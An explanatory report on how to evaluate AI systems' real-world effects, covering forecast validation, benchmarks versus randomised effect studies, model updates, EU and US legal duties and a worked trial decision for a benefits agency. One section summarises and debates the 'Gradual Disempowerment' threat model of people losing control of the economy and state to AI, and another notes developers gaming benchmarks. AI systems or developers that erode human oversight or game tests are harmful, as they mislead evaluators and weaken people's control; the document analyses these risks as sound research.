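A model should first reproduce the past. If a traffic model gets last year's journey times wrong, nobody should trust its forecast. However, passing this test is only weak evidence that the forecast is right, because a modeller with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data.

A harder test is to predict data that the modeller has held back. A forecaster could fit a model to figures up to 2024, predict 2025 and check whether the prediction beats a simple rule such as "the same as last year". Larooij and Törnberg's review describes one simulation that gave shopping agents part of real customers' Amazon histories and tested them on the remaining purchases. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) similarly tests whether a model can predict how a particular person responded to a post. For language models, the held-out period should come after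 their training data ends, because otherwise they may reproduce outcomes from that data instead of predicting them.

The modeller should then vary the uncertain inputs and publish the range of results along with the central estimate. If each input in the growth formula can lie anywhere between Acemoglu's value and Aghion and Bunel's, the gain ranges from 0.66% to 6.8%, and using the midpoint of each input gives 2.7%.

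In simulations with language models, even the layout of the instructions can change the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Describing the same character in prose, bullet points or a table changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1 point. Some results hold up better when the setup changes. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation, and the echo chambers persisted when the agents moved to a platform resembling Twitter.

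Forecasters should publish their predictions before the outcome is known, so that they cannot adjust the model or choose a more flattering measure afterwards. Li and colleagues already knew the YouTube results when they made their comparison. They recommend that researchers next make predictions with a simulation before running the experiment on people.

### The record of AI forecasts

Published forecasts make it possible to see how forecasters go wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events:

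| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
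| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 surveyed AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

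Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, many of the misses come from the same mistake and are therefore weak evidence that the next set of forecasts will also be too low.

The last row matters most for forecasting effects. AI's abilities and revenue grew faster than expected, but its effects on the whole economy did not. Raising a forecast of job losses in line with the surprises on benchmarks would have made the forecast less accurate. A model of AI's effects therefore needs separate assumptions about what AI can do, how many people will use it, and what changes when they do.

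AI systems can now make forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a small margin that could easily be due to chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first, among the remaining challenges.

A forecast of an AI system's effects compares what would happen with the system and without it. For example, a forecaster might estimate how much traffic would slow down if every driver used a certain app, compared with if nobody did. At most one of these will happen, so nobody can fully score the estimate. Forecasters could instead predict the results of randomised trials before the trials finish, because a trial measures outcomes both with and without the system. Good predictions for 50 such trials would be a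 reason to trust the same forecasters about a system that nobody can test. They would be weaker evidence about effects that appear only at full scale, because small trials miss those effects.

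## How effect studies compare in practice with behaviour and capability tests

A hospital or ministry with a fixed budget has to divide it between testing a model and studying what happens when people use it. Tests are usually cheaper and faster, even laborious ones such as the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and people judge the results. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three people grade each of 240 projects. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, which comes to about 137 hours per model. They also paid freelancers an average of $41 for each of 550 past projects, or about $22,500 in total, but they don't have to pay for the projects again when later models attempt them.

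The table compares such tests with some of the effect studies from earlier sections:

| | Capability and behaviour tests | Effect studies |
|---|---|---|
| Time to result | Days or weeks | Four weeks for the OpenAI and MIT chatbot trial, two years for the Danish study of pay |
| Cost | About 137 hours of grading per model for the Remote Labor Index, and far less if software can mark the answers | $50 to $150 an hour for each developer in METR's trials, up to $24,480 in bonuses for Zhao and colleagues' two-week ban |
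| Repeatability | High, if the questions stay secret and the setup stays the same | Low, because people, workplaces and models change |
| Who can run it | Anyone with access to the model and the test | Anyone who can persuade users, employers or clinics to take part |
| Attribution to one model | Yes, together with the software that runs it | Only if the trial fixes the version; national statistics cover all models at once |
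| Available before release | Yes | Only as small studies with recruited users |

Tests are harder to repeat than they look. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer screen. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of three models on 14 benchmarks with those of HELM, another evaluation project. Four benchmarks were sensitive to formatting. On the other ten, the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, but three models are too few to show much.

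Developers also have reasons to game tests. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. They also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the intended ability. Effect studies have had similar trouble. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the social sciences went through a replication crisis, and that researchers responded with measures such as registering their plans in advance and pooling results.

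A company could try to avoid the cost of an effect study by using records it already collects. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using self-driving cars as their example. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but the counts aren't adjusted for how far each company's cars drove. If one company reports 20 crashes after its cars drive 20 million miles, and another reports 10 after 2 million miles, the first company's crash rate is a fifth of the second's. Even the rates may mislead if one company's cars drive mostly on quiet roads.

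### When the model changes before the results arrive

The hardest practical problem for effect studies is that developers replace models within months, while many outcomes take years to appear. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released versions 5.1 and 5.2 by November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports Remote Labor Index scores of 17.9% for version 5.1 and 41.3% for version 5.2. If a school had begun a two-year study of an AI tutor built on Fable in June, its pupils could have used three versions by Christmas, and the final result would describe a mixture of models that no other school could buy.

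One response is to study a mechanism that outlasts any single model. For example, in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) used 2.26 million contracts from Upwork, a freelancing website, to examine whether AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so that clients care less about who does it and more about the price.

One study trained a statistical model to predict how many contracts each of 49,610 workers would get, based on the worker's profile, reputation and hourly rate, and calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions. It then used difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less exposure to AI. In the most exposed categories, the importance of skills, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to categories with no exposure, while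 the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. The effects were largest near the end of the data, in March 2026.

A one-year study would have missed the growth in these effects. The finding concerns AI in general, so a new model doesn't make it obsolete. But the mechanism could change, for example if agents learn to complete whole projects and some clients stop hiring freelancers altogether. The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, and those people may have been affected most.

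Researchers can also repeat a short trial whenever the model changes. METR's first trial with programmers found that AI slowed them down, and its second suggested that AI now saved them time, but the pay and the developers' willingness to work without AI had changed along with the models. To detect a change in an effect as reliably as one trial detects an effect of the same size, researchers need two trials that are each twice as large, or four times as many people overall. A series of one-month trials also cannot show whether an AI tutor improves exam results three years later.

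A company about to upgrade its AI model can randomise which teams get the new version first, for example by keeping half of them on the old one for two months. Nobody has to work without AI, so this avoids the refusals that biased METR's second trial. However, it measures only the value of the upgrade. Suppose the old version made people 5% less productive than they would be without AI, and the new version makes them 3% more productive than the old one did. The upgrade looks like a success, but people are still about 2% less productive than they would be without AI.

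Without a randomised experiment, researchers can use a product's release date to study its effects. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) measured each US company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with their weekly use. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job adverts. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. The result is only loosely tied to that release, because rival agents may have improved in the same months and share prices reflect much besides AI.

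Evaluators can avoid a long wait if they have an early indicator that reliably predicts the slow outcome. Doctors judge some drugs by blood pressure because earlier trials linked falls in blood pressure to fewer strokes. An indicator for AI needs similar evidence from several trials that systems that improve the indicator also improve the outcome. Penda's AI tool reduced diagnostic errors in one study but made no significant difference to treatment failure in a later trial, so even a plausible indicator such as diagnostic errors may not predict patients' health. An indicator may also stop working when the model changes. How much people edit an AI's drafts may reveal the faults of a weak model, but people may stop reading the drafts of a better one.

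For a company with thousands of users, randomly assigning users to the old or new version is probably the most useful method for the effort, because the company has to roll out the upgrade anyway. Evaluators still need long studies for slow outcomes such as children's learning, and should record which version each person used and when, so they can check whether the results differ between versions.

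### The case for testing before release

None of these remedies helps with harms that must not happen even once. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2 capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons, so its safeguards pass many questions on these subjects to less capable models. A developer can test for such abilities before release, whereas a researcher who relied on effects alone would have to wait for somebody to attempt an attack.

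Even when waiting is acceptable, studying rare events takes a great deal of data. Lin and colleagues report that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes between self-driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company whose cars have killed nobody needs about 300 million miles of driving to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. One analysis of Waymo's cars covered 7.14 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause an average of 0.07 deaths at that rate. Over 300 million miles, the company would update the software many times, and each update could introduce new faults. But engineers can run the same thousand simulated near-collisions on every update before it reaches the road.

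Tests can also cover situations that a field study might never encounter. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends benchmarks on the grounds that nobody can check a system under every possible condition, so a representative set of examples has to stand in for the rest. Regular retesting may also require fewer tests, since developers could run some on each version and estimate the other scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' scores on 49 benchmarks from their other scores, with a median error below 15% for 35 of them, but this doesn't show that benchmark scores predict harm.

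Tests are most useful when the danger comes from a model's own abilities or behaviour, though a reassuring score can still be wrong if the examples left out the situation that matters. They are much less useful when the harm comes from many systems used together, each of which does its job properly.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its instructions. If they are right, no test of a single model would reveal the problem. Their argument has six steps:

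1. Economies, states and other large systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of this influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
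4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can lead to losses in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. A government funded by taxes on its workers has good reason to educate and listen to them, and it relies on officials and soldiers, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with today's oil-rich states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

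The fifth step explains why an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, might fail. People would have money to spend, but they would rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Each AI system involved could pass every behaviour test, because the problem is how little the government needs its citizens.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account treats technology as the main force in history. The account includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, and it leaves out serious conflict, in which workers might strike or voters might elect a party that restricts AI. Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it.

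This objection weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth and unopposed more than the claim that people could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that firms and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that AI could make strikes and protests less effective. Jedlička is right that people have often changed the course of a technology, but in those cases employers and governments still needed people's work. Neither side estimates how strong the opposing forces are.

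Effect studies could help to settle the matter if they measured human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of popular content that people create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are.
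- **Politics:** the complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes.

Most of these track how much AI does, which is a doubtful measure of how much influence people have lost. A town council could let AI draft its entire budget and still follow residents' wishes closely. The last item is the most direct measure, and an evaluator could estimate it with difference-in-differences. Suppose a 10-point rise in residents' support for better buses used to increase the average council's bus budget by 4%. If the increase falls to 1% in councils that adopt AI and stays at 4% in the others, AI has probably weakened residents' influence.

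Kulveit and colleagues also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI, restricting AI's ownership of assets and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries could profit by evading them, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that society would have to do much of the work of managing this risk after AI is in use. That is a strong reason to fund effect studies as well as tests, even if the full scenario is unlikely.

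### What a rise in the Remote Labor Index shows

Some tests come closer to economic outcomes because they are made of real work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects in fields ranging from architecture to game development, each with a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Graders compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

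In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had rates of about 21%. AI has clearly become much better at finishing self-contained projects without help.

The automation rate is not the share of freelance work that AI can take over, though. Mazeika and colleagues covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client. The rate also counts a small project as much as a large one. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every attempt fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

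Whether clients switch to AI also depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and an attempt by AI costs $50, including the client's time to check it. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost per project is then:

- **At a 2.5% success rate:** $50 + (0.975 × $200) = $245
- **At a 41.3% success rate:** $50 + (0.587 × $200) = about $167

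The rise in the success rate turns a loss of $45 into a saving of $33. But if checking is harder and each attempt costs $90, trying AI first costs about $207 even at the higher rate, and hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. A higher score could therefore greatly change logo design, where clients can judge the result quickly, but have little effect on engineering drawings, which are harder to check.

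Making work cheaper doesn't necessarily reduce employment either. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment to grow, and that some customers want to deal with a person or need someone to be accountable.

Evidence from freelancers shows that the index is only loosely connected to the labour market. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022, years before the best agent completed even 2.5% of the index's projects. AI can reduce demand for freelancers without completing whole projects, for example if clients use it to write their own text. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. A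 rise in the index is a good reason to look for changes in freelance work, but it doesn't show their size or direction.

### Testing whether a score predicts an outcome

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument and argues that conclusions drawn from a score depend on assumptions that must be justified separately. To justify a conclusion about the real world, an evaluator has to measure both the score and the outcome in several deployments.

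Bean and colleagues found that a model's medical exam scores were poor predictors of how well people did with its help, though the study could measure only users' conclusions, not their health.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examined 28 real deployments in which test results did not match usefulness. One involved a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. They conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. Their cases show that the gap occurs in many fields, but not how often a good score misleads, because they don't include deployments in which the test predicted the outcome well.

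In a hypothetical fuller study, a software supplier offers several models to 30 call centres. Each centre randomly assigns its staff to one of two models, and the pair of models differs from centre to centre. The evaluator then checks whether pairs with a larger gap in test scores also have a larger gap in problems resolved per hour. Randomising within each centre matters because the centres that buy the best models may also have the best managers.

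Suppose each extra 10 points on the test is associated with 0.2 more problems resolved per hour. If a new model scores 5 points higher than the current one, the evaluator can predict a gain of 0.1 problems per hour, publish the prediction and check it with a trial in a few centres. If such predictions keep coming true, the test score is a validated early indicator, and the supplier no longer needs a full study of every version.

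More deployments make it easier to tell a real correlation from chance. With 10 centres, chance could easily produce any correlation below about 0.63, but with 30 the threshold falls to about 0.36. Each centre's gain also has to be measured fairly precisely. If the true correlation is 0.7 but half of the variation in measured gains is noise, the observed correlation will be only about 0.5.

The link between test scores and effects may not last. If all the models in the study scored between 60 and 80, the results are a poor guide to a model that scores 95, because agents may have no use for the extra ability. Developers may also train their models on questions like those in the test, which could raise scores without helping anyone resolve a customer's problem. The supplier should therefore repeat the trial in the same few centres with every major release.

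## Who must evaluate effects, and how results become decisions

AI developers publish little detail about their models' social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly independent studies. It looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

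The researchers scored each topic from 0 to 3. They gave 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to make sense of it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

That gap comes partly from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for independent papers by topic, so a paper that didn't evaluate bias wasn't counted for bias, whereas a developer's report that left bias out scored 0. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a bad test described in full could score 3.

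Comparing developers' reporting with their own past reporting avoids the first problem and shows a decline. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

In ten interviews, people who work for developers gave several reasons for gaps in evaluation and reporting. One said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required, and that the political climate was a reason to play down bias. Another said that companies keep quiet about their environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. Others said they lacked staff or good methods. Ten people can't represent the industry, but their reasons matter for policy because different gaps need different remedies. A legal duty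 could get companies to publish their electricity use, but it won't produce a good test of privacy if none exists.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias, but they need the developer to tell them how much electricity its training took and what its data labellers earned.

Reuel and colleagues covered only "base-level" properties, which evaluators can study without knowing where people will use a model. They left out effects on society, such as changes in trust, inequality and jobs. A developer could therefore score 3 on every topic without anyone knowing whether its model causes a benefits agency to wrongly refuse people. Whether it does depends largely on the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

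### What outsiders need from developers and deployers

An outside evaluator needs at least four kinds of information:

| Information | Who has it | What it helps an evaluator do |
|---|---|---|
| How much people use the system, and for what | Developer and deployer | Tell a useless tool from an unused one |
| Model versions and update dates | Developer and deployer | Check whether results changed after an update |
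| Rollout dates for each office or team | Deployer | Compare offices that have the system with those still waiting |
| Complaints, appeals and their results | Mostly the deployer | Find harms that nobody thought to measure |

Suppose a charity that advises benefit claimants gets 20% more calls about refusals this spring. A new claim form might be the reason. But if the benefits agency publishes the dates when caseworkers in each area got an AI assistant, the charity may find that calls rose by 35% in areas with the assistant and by 5% elsewhere. That difference would be good grounds for a proper study.

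Rollout dates and version numbers reveal nothing about individuals, so organisations can simply publish them. Usage records and complaints need more care. There are several ways to share them:

- **Publish totals.** The agency can leave out very small groups, but this isn't always enough. If it publishes 57 complaints for a region and 56 for all the region's offices but one, anyone can work out that the last office had one. Adding a small random number to each total hides single people and hardly affects large comparisons.
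- **Let researchers work in a secure system.** Approved researchers analyse records without names on the agency's computers, and staff check the results before they leave.
- **Run the researcher's analysis for them.** The researcher sends code or questions and gets back only totals, much as in Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups. The researcher has to trust the company to run the analysis properly, unless an auditor can repeat it.
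- **Ask users to donate their data.** This respects their choice, but people who agree may differ from those who don't.

A deployer's licence may also forbid it from testing the system it bought. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that was about to buy a generative AI product when it found that the licence banned any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Buyers with less legal expertise might not notice such a clause.

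### Existing legal duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An AI assistant that proposes whether someone should get a benefit would probably count as high-risk. The assessment must describe:

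1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. who is likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to those people
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to a national regulator and must update the assessment if any of this changes.

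This duty was to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 27 covers. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A European benefits agency that launched its assistant tomorrow could therefore use it for more than three years before it had to complete the assessment.

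The amendments also let deployers in the European Union use sensitive data, such as health records, to check for bias if no other data will do. Deployers must protect the data, delete them afterwards and keep them from other parties. An agency could use health records to check whether claimants with mental illness fare worse, but an outside researcher might have to ask the agency to run the analysis.

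The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, public health and users' mental wellbeing. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

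The Act also gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask a company directly for public data, though the Weizenbaum Institute found that platforms stalled some requests and that the data were sometimes poor. For non-public data, such as internal documents, researchers need approval from a national regulator. This second route opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had made almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained access. The route covers only the designated services, so researchers can't use it to get the records of a benefits agency whose assistant runs on the same model as ChatGPT.

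Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they put an automated decision system into service. The answers place the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set the current rules for federal agencies in two memos in April 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, an agency must test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it, and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. An independent reviewer within the agency must check the assessment, and the agency must monitor the system once it is in use. Contracts with suppliers must allow monitoring and independent evaluation. A later administration can withdraw these memos without asking Congress,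 and they don't bind state governments or private employers.

### Predicted and measured impacts

Most of these assessments contain predictions, which are guesses until somebody checks them. For example, before launch, the benefits agency might write that caseworkers could come to trust the drafts too much, and that training will prevent this.

Monitoring provides information but doesn't measure an effect by itself. If 4.6% of claims end in a wrongful refusal after launch, the assistant may have raised the rate from 4% or lowered it from 5%. To measure the effect, the agency has to compare 4.6% with what the rate would have been without the assistant.

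Article 27 doesn't require such a comparison. The AI Act separately requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but an agency could do so without learning whether wrongful refusals rose because of the assistant. The Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits* reviewed several assessment schemes, including Canada's, and found that they focus on the period before launch and pay little attention to real outcomes or benefits. The lab, part of a US fair-housing organisation, offers its own framework of 60 scored questions, which gives more weight to benefits but still compares "anticipated" benefits with risks.

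Predictions are still worth writing down, because an agency can act on them before anyone gets hurt. They would be more useful if the law required predictions that someone could later prove wrong, such as "wrongful refusals will rise by no more than 1 percentage point".

### The case for continuing evaluation

Ho and colleagues argue that governments should base their oversight of AI on continuing evaluation of whole systems in use, and that US law already allows this. They rely on three older bodies of law. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and report results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their most important programmes. Procurement rules let agencies test products before buying them and require suppliers to prove that quality is maintained.

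Ho and colleagues propose matching the effort spent on evaluation to the level of risk. Every AI project would report on its performance each year. Contracts would also require suppliers to monitor quality, preferably with an independent evaluator. For the most important systems, agencies would run pilots or randomised trials. Ho and colleagues say both methods can establish cause and effect, but a pilot can do so only with a comparison group.

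One of their examples is a randomised trial in Colorado, where an AI tool helped staff establish the facts in benefits claims. Staff liked the tool, and work went faster than before, but people using it were no faster than the comparison group. Without that group, the state might have bought the tool for time savings it didn't produce.

Few agencies do this. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, including facial recognition, but it mentioned none of them in its 2025 evaluation plan.

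One objection is the cost. The US Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. A federal unit that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies has closed. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing experts from universities and asking foundations to pay for some trials, but the duty to evaluate is permanent, and agencies cannot rely on temporary staff and grants to meet it indefinitely.

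The time an evaluation takes is easier to judge against the system's possible benefits. If the invented benefits agency refuses 30% of claims, a trial with 10,000 claims in each arm would require experts to decide about 6,000 refusals again. At three hours each, this would take 18,000 hours, or 15% of the 120,000 hours that the assistant might save in a year. That is a reasonable amount of work for a system that the agency may use for years, but far too much for a tool that sorts internal emails.

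Another objection is that evaluation will become a box-ticking exercise. This has often happened under the 1993 law. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 but took 218, then set its 2025 target at 215. US border officials reported that a system for spotting dangerous travellers and cargo had exceeded all its targets, but none of the targets covered its accuracy or how often it flagged innocent people.

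Ho and colleagues accept that this can happen. They say it depends on whether agencies choose specific outcomes and give outsiders access, and whether suppliers face consequences for refusing evaluation or missing the standards in their contracts. They are probably right, but their own examples show that a legal duty to evaluate doesn't secure any of these conditions. An agency can make evaluation harder to fake by deciding in advance which results would make it stop using the system.

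### The benefits agency's decision

The agency should introduce its assistant in stages and decide beforehand what would allow it to move from each stage to the next. It might start with one of its 30 offices, then expand to a randomly chosen half, and only then to all of them. One office decides about 670 claims a month and usually refuses about 27 of them wrongly. If the share of claims wrongly refused rose by 1 percentage point, that would add only about 7 a month, which could easily be chance, so the first stage is for finding obvious faults. If a letter quotes another claimant's medical records, for example, the agency should stop at once.

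The second stage is the trial. Before it starts, the agency decides that it will tolerate at most 1 percentage point more wrongful refusals, equivalent to 2,400 more people a year. It also writes down what it will do with the result:

| 95% interval for the rise in wrongful refusals | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 1 point | Expand, if the benefits justify any harm |
| Includes 1 point | Do not expand; pause, fix or extend the trial |
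| Entirely above 1 point | Withdraw the assistant |

After a month, each arm has decided 10,000 claims. Experts find that 4.6% of claims with the assistant ended in a wrongful refusal, compared with 4.0% without it. The interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}

Here p₁ is 0.046, p₂ is 0.040 and n is 10,000. This gives 0.6 ± 0.56 percentage points, or about 0.04 to 1.16. The formula treats the claims as independent, so correcting for how they are grouped by office would make the interval wider.

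The whole interval is above zero, so the assistant has probably done harm. The best estimate is below the limit, but the interval extends beyond it. If the agency had considered every size of effect equally plausible beforehand, there would now be about a 98% chance of some increase and an 8% chance of an increase above 1 point. The agency can't expand the assistant's use under its own rules.

Pausing the assistant protects claimants immediately. On the best estimate, the assistant causes 60 more wrongful refusals a month in the trial offices. But those offices would lose the staff time it was saving, up to 5,000 hours a month.

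**Fixing** the assistant makes sense if the agency can find out where the extra refusals come from. If most involve missing medical evidence, the agency could block such refusals, as its STPA analysis suggested. However, if it searches through enough types of claim, it will find one that looks bad by chance, so it should test the new version on new claims.

Extending the trial makes the estimate more precise. If the rates stayed the same for two more months, the interval would shrink to about 0.28 to 0.92 points, which is below the limit. But another 120 people would be wrongly refused in that time. The agency can prevent most of these wrongful refusals by having the experts check refusals before the letters go out instead of afterwards. It would still learn what the caseworkers had decided, though some claimants would wait longer.

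The best choice is probably to pause, fix the assistant and run a new trial in which experts check refusals before anyone receives them. Extending the current trial could at best show that the harm is below the agency's limit, and a 0.6-point increase would still mean 1,440 more wrongful refusals a year.

The agency could also use the time it saves to check refusals. At three hours each, 120,000 hours would be enough for second checks on 40,000 of its 72,000 refusals a year, though the agency would then save no time overall. If it picked the refusals at random, the checks would have to catch only about a quarter of the wrongful ones among them to cancel out the rise. If they caught more, claimants would be better off than before the agency introduced the assistant. The agency would also need to test this in a trial.

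The agency has to set its limit before it sees the results because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. A manager who has promised savings could see 1.16 and decide that 1.5 had always been a sensible limit, while an opponent of the assistant could insist on zero. The limit is a judgement about how much harm to claimants the agency will risk for faster work, so claimants' advisers should help choose it. Publishing the limit makes it harder to change quietly. Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check after a disappointing pilot, which shows that a public body can stop a project it has invested in, but an agency shouldn't assume it will be willing to do the same.

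The agency should also decide in advance how many times it will check the results. If the assistant had no effect and the agency tested for one at the usual 5% significance level after each of five equal batches of claims, it would have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one at least once. Using a level of about 1.6% for each test brings the overall risk back to 5%. The agency may reasonably accept weaker evidence for stopping than for expanding, since a needless pause wastes staff time while a needless expansion could leave sick people without money.

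If a later version passes and the agency adopts it everywhere, the agency can keep a small, randomly chosen share of claims on the old process. Otherwise it will have nothing to compare the assistant with when the supplier next changes the model.
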